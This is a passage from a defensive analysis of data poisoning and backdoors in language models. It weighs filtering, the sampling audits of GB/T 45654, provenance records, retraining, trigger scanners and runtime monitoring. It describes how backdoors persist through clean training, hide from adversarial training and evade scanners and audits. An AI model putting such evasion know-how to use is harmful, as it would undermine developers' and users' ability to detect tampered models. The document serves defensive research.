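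A developer who knows the topic can also remove too many documents without doing much harm. The strict filter's 8.42 percent would be about 22 million of the 260 million documents in the example, which is an acceptable loss if they include the dangerous ones. Without a known topic, the developer would do no better than removing 22 million documents at random, which would catch only about 21 of the 250 poisoned ones.

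Missed documents also matter more in poisoning, because a few hundred pages can be enough for a backdoor attack, whereas they would probably teach a model little about a broad scientific subject. A filter that caught 60 percent of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, a number at which the attack by Souly and colleagues failed. That would be a useful defence against an attacker who hadn't expected a filter, but one who had could plant more documents.

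A topic filter that removed the false claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would also remove true warnings against combining them. The developer would have to check the claim itself, as the medical knowledge-graph screen by Alber and colleagues does with a model's answers. Such a check needs a reliable reference for each subject, and most of the web deals with subjects that have none.

### Looking for unusual text

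A developer who doesn't know what to look for can use software to search for documents that differ statistically from the rest. The NSA and its partners recommend this kind of anomaly detection before training. It could well catch long runs of random tokens, but an attacker can write poisoned documents that resemble the rest of the corpus.

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested this on fine-tuning data in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, all on mathematics. The poison was meant to make a model reveal questions that other people had contributed. They ran three text anomaly detectors, each on the questions, the answers and both together, for nine set-ups.

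Five of the nine methods found no poisoned examples. The best, with an F1 score of 0.378, caught 38.8 percent of them, and 36.9 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another caught 40 percent, but 98 percent of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. A language model that checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy caught only 4.1 percent.

The researchers set the cutoffs to flag 2 percent of the examples, about the true share of poison. A real developer wouldn't know that share, so these results are worse for the detectors than they first appear. But this poison consisted of ordinary-looking questions and answers, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors would catch cruder poison.

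Comparing documents with each other may work better than judging them one by one, because poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to filter collections of images with text. Its software looks for repeated phrases and for examples whose images resemble one group while their text resembles another. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data.

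That is a very good result, but it depended on the poison being fairly common. In tests that varied the amount of poison in one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5 percent. The rate in the 260-million-document example is about 50,000 times lower than 5 percent. The filter also removed 5 to 10 percent of each clean collection from a single source and 20 percent of a clean mixed collection, so a large removal doesn't prove anyone attacked the data.

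Even a high detection rate may not stop an attack. Against one attack, the filter caught 91 percent of the poison. In a separate control experiment on that attack, removing only the detected examples left it working 79 percent of the time, while removing all the poison cut this to 1.6 percent. These were image-and-text models, so the figures may not carry over to text-only models, but developers shouldn't assume that removing most of the poison removes most of the danger. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) reported that some poisoning survives defences applied to the data.

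### What can a sample of 4,000 find?

GB/T 45654's audit has people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data. For the corpus of 260 million documents, the chance that the sample includes even one of the 250 poisoned ones is

1 − (1 − 250 / 260,000,000)<sup>4,000</sup> ≈ 0.0038

or about 0.4 percent. The audit would miss all of them more than 99 times in 100. If one did turn up and the checker recognised it, the corpus would still pass. A pass mark of 96 percent tolerates 160 failures in 4,000.

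The assessor would need a random sample of about 3.1 million documents to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one poisoned document. At a minute per document, reading the sample would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. That person would also have to recognize that a fluent page containing a strange string was poisoned and not just badly formatted.

The software check covers enough documents to include poisoned ones, but its pass mark is also too lenient for them to affect the result. It must cover at least 10 percent of the data, which is 26 million documents, including about 25 poisoned ones. The 98 percent pass mark allows 520,000 of those documents to fail. Even if the software flagged all 25, the result would be the same unless someone also investigated the individual flags. Poison alone would reliably make the corpus fail the manual audit only if it made up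 more than 4 percent of the corpus, or over 10.4 million documents.

In the standard's defense, these thresholds are meant to limit bad content, not to find rare planted text. A random sample of 4,000 is a good way to estimate whether 2 percent or 6 percent of a corpus is obscene, and a model trained on the cleaner corpus will probably produce less obscenity. The same sample can't be expected to find 250 planted documents. The criticism applies better to anyone who treats a passed audit as evidence that a corpus contains no poison. The standard also requires providers to inspect their models for backdoors, which suggests its drafters saw the gap.

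### Provenance after an attack

Hashes and signatures reveal changes to stored data, and records of page addresses help a developer find everything collected from a site reported as hostile. Neither exposes a page that was already poisoned when the crawler collected it. Such a page would also pass GB/T 45654's check of collection records, since the recorded address and time would be accurate.

How much the records help with tracing depends on how the attacker spread the documents. If all 250 were on one site, a single report could lead the developer to all of them. If each was on a different site, a report about one page would reveal only one address. To find the rest, the developer would have to know or guess something the pages shared, such as the trigger, and search the corpus for it.

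Finding poisoned documents doesn't repair a model already trained on them. The developer can remove the documents and retrain, which may cost millions for a large model, or try to remove their effect from the existing model. Good records make retraining possible. A developer that kept no copy of its corpus might not be able to reproduce the model at all.

### Can clean training remove a backdoor?

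The experiments on diluting backdoors and on later training give little reason to rely on more clean training to counter poisoning. NSA and its partners suggest outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones during training, and GB/T 45654 names fine-tuning as one way to deal with a backdoor afterwards. Both are attractive because they don't require finding the poison, but Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoor, for example, survived three stages of clean training.

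Training a model against bad behaviour can make a backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that this happened in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, where researchers searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave in response. The model probably learned to ignore prompts that only resembled the trigger while still responding to the real one.

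Latent adversarial training is a more promising method. Developers disturb the model's internal activity, rather than its prompts, to push it towards a bad behaviour, then train it to behave well anyway. Matsuoka reports that a targeted form of this training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. The developer still has to decide which bad behaviour to train against, which is reasonable for harmful requests but difficult if the attacker has chosen something obscure.

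Another approach is to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, does this with reinforcement learning and builds defences on the triggers the model outputs. If this works beyond the paper's own models, developers could search the corpus for the trigger, find the poisoned documents and use provenance records to trace their sources.

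Developers can also delete parts of the model, on the theory that a backdoor uses fewer of them than general knowledge does. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models. For backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, removing half of certain components cut average attack success from about 21 percent to between 7 and 10 percent. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test, which would be a serious loss for any commercial product.

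Deletion worked less well against backdoors that made a model's answers hostile in tone. Removing half of the components cut the attack's success rate from 46 percent to about 26 percent, with a similar loss of general knowledge. Removing 90 percent left the models scoring no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor still worked 61 to 81 percent of the time.

GB/T 45654 also suggests machine unlearning, but O'Brien and colleagues describe current methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate. They also found that some safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. They studied dangerous knowledge, not backdoors, but a hospital that fine-tunes a repaired model on its own documents should still test it again, because the repair may not have lasted.

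### Scanning the finished model for backdoors

Since ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on a weakness of the attack. Models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

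- It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different settings to vary the output.
- It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
- It scores fragments of those strings by how much they behave like a trigger inside the model.
- It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

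The scoring combines three signs of a trigger. The model tends to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the text it would normally have written becomes unlikely. For a candidate *x*, the scanner computes

*L*(*x*) = γ*L*<sub>attention</sub> + δ*L*<sub>entropy</sub> + ζ*L*<sub>divergence</sub>

averaged over several prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. *L*<sub>attention</sub> measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, *L*<sub>entropy</sub> measures the unpredictability of the output, and *L*<sub>divergence</sub> measures how likely the normal text remains. A real trigger should make all three low.

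The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8 percent) with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence. It found working triggers in five of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It works without information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, although the researchers used a separate test for insecure code in the last step.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13.

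The scanner also works better when a backdoor responds to approximate versions of its trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so reconstructing part of the trigger can be enough. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors rarely responded to strings similar to their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more precisely, and that their work doesn't cover triggers that depend on context.

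Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so a bank or hospital that only queries a commercial chatbot can't run it. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that attackers planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. A model may memorise 250 documents scattered through its pretraining data much less well than examples from a small fine-tuning set, which would leave the scanner less to recover.

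A trigger is hard to find when it is a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used only free generation with short outputs, not Microsoft's full scanner, so the result is stronger evidence that the scan would have a weak starting point than that it would fail.

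### Finding a trigger when the bad behaviour is known

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender different information. In their test, the defender has the model's files and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean copy of the model and no idea of the trigger. The models tested had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

In the most successful method, the researchers inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three other methods were more sophisticated and used the model's parameters to build a suspicious prompt, but they never recovered the trigger.

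A success rate of half is more modest than it sounds, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates and inserted it in the position used in training. The experiment shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. A random ten-letter trigger would almost certainly not be on a list of 24,000 candidates.

Strings that nobody planted as triggers can produce the same behaviour. In one of the models with 8 billion parameters, half of these ordinary candidates made the model comply with at least 53 percent of harmful requests. A defender would be right to reject such a model, but couldn't tell from this test whether anyone had poisoned it. Hughes and colleagues found that analysing the model's internal workings could remove most of these misleading candidates.

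Some backdoors also respond to inputs related to their intended trigger, which helps the defender. A backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden responded to the names of two other American presidents in up to 97 percent of tests. A tester who tried the names of well-known politicians could therefore find it without guessing the exact one. But Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's internal activity and succeeded only with toy backdoors. Their methods failed in more realistic models, even though the researchers knew the planted behaviour.

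Hughes and colleagues found a small clue to the poisoning in standard benchmark scores. The poisoned models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of clean models trained the same way, but their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points. A defender would need a clean version of the same model to make this comparison, and the researchers consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has one.

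### Scanning without the model's files

A customer who can only send prompts has weaker tools. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that the conversation drifts into the trigger. Across six backdoored models, the test found a trigger in 2.16 percent of rounds, compared with 0.83 percent for repeating the same prompt. Neither method found a trigger in one of the six models.

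Repeating the test can raise the chance of finding a trigger. If every round had the same independent 2.16 percent chance, 100 rounds would find one about 89 percent of the time. But the test also gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. At that rate, 100 rounds would raise at least one false alarm about 16 percent of the time. The real figures vary by model, and the test failed completely on one of them.

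Some outside scans use more than the text of an answer. A scanner called BAIT, for example, uses the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens to reconstruct a fixed harmful output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests of BAIT on 125 language models, of which about half were backdoored and three were closed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT detected between 43 and 92 percent of their backdoored models, depending on the model family, but didn't finish within 24 hours on one of the four families they tried.

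The gap between these methods is a good reason for GB/T 45654 to make the provider responsible for scanning, even though the standard's assessor reviews only documents. A provider has the files and can run the best available scanner, while its customers usually can't.

### Monitoring a model in use

If a backdoor escapes all of these checks, someone may still notice it when it activates. GB/T 45654, in CSET's translation, requires providers to monitor inputs continuously for attacks such as prompt injection and to have emergency measures ready. NSA and its partners also recommend monitoring outputs. Both kinds of monitoring depend on recognising something suspicious in a prompt or an answer.

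A trigger might stand out in a prompt if it is a rare string, but not if it is an ordinary file path. Outputs can be easier to judge. A monitor can stop an AI agent from downloading and running a program from an unfamiliar server without knowing the trigger. It is much harder to detect a chatbot giving one patient the wrong advice about warfarin, because the answer looks like any other.

A provider with access to the model's internal activity can do better, at least in controlled tests. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Software that separated the models' internal activity into distinct patterns could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Blocking some of those patterns also stopped the switch. However, the patterns that best detected the trigger weren't always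 the ones that controlled the behaviour, so a provider could detect the trigger reliably and still not know how to disable the backdoor.

The researchers knew the triggers they were studying, which a provider normally wouldn't. Matsuoka describes detectors that didn't require this knowledge because they were trained on general contrasts between good and bad behaviour. In experimental models with known backdoors, these detectors had a more than 99 percent chance of ranking a random triggered case above a random ordinary one (a measure called AUROC).

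That score could still mean many false alarms for a popular service. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a trigger, and the monitor catches 99 percent of triggered prompts but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. For every million prompts, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and find about one real attack. The provider could use such a monitor to slow down or double-check risky actions, but people couldn't investigate every flag. Monitoring also starts after release, so the first successful use of a backdoor may cause harm before anyone detects it.

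### How the measures compare

Few of these measures are strictly required by law today, since GB/T 45654 and EN 304 223 are voluntary and Articles 10 and 15 of the EU's AI Act don't apply yet.

| Measure | Who requires or advises it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening sources | GB/T 45654 requires it; NSA and its partners advise using reliable sources | Sites with a large share of prohibited content | Poison on mostly clean sites, or spread over many sites |
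| Filtering content | GB/T 45654, EN 304 223 and, for errors in high-risk systems' data, Article 10 | Prohibited material and topics the developer can define | Unknown triggers and fluent false claims |
| Sampling audit | GB/T 45654 | A corpus in which more than about 4 percent of items are unacceptable | A few hundred documents among millions |
| Provenance records and hashes | GB/T 45654 and EN 304 223 require records; NSA and its partners also advise hashes and signatures | Changes to stored data, and pages from a source already known to be hostile | Pages that were hostile when the crawler collected them |
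| Further clean training | GB/T 45654 suggests it as a repair; NSA and its partners advise adding clean data during training | Some behaviours that the new training covers | Backdoors with behaviour the developer hasn't thought of |
| Scanning the model | GB/T 45654 requires regular inspection; Article 15 requires measures to detect poisoning where appropriate | Many short, fixed triggers, if the tester has the model's files | Many triggers based on meaning or context, and most backdoors in models the tester can only query |
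| Monitoring in use | GB/T 45654 requires it; EN 304 223 and NSA and its partners advise it | Visibly harmful actions and some unusual internal activity | Plausible false answers, and harm done before anyone responds |
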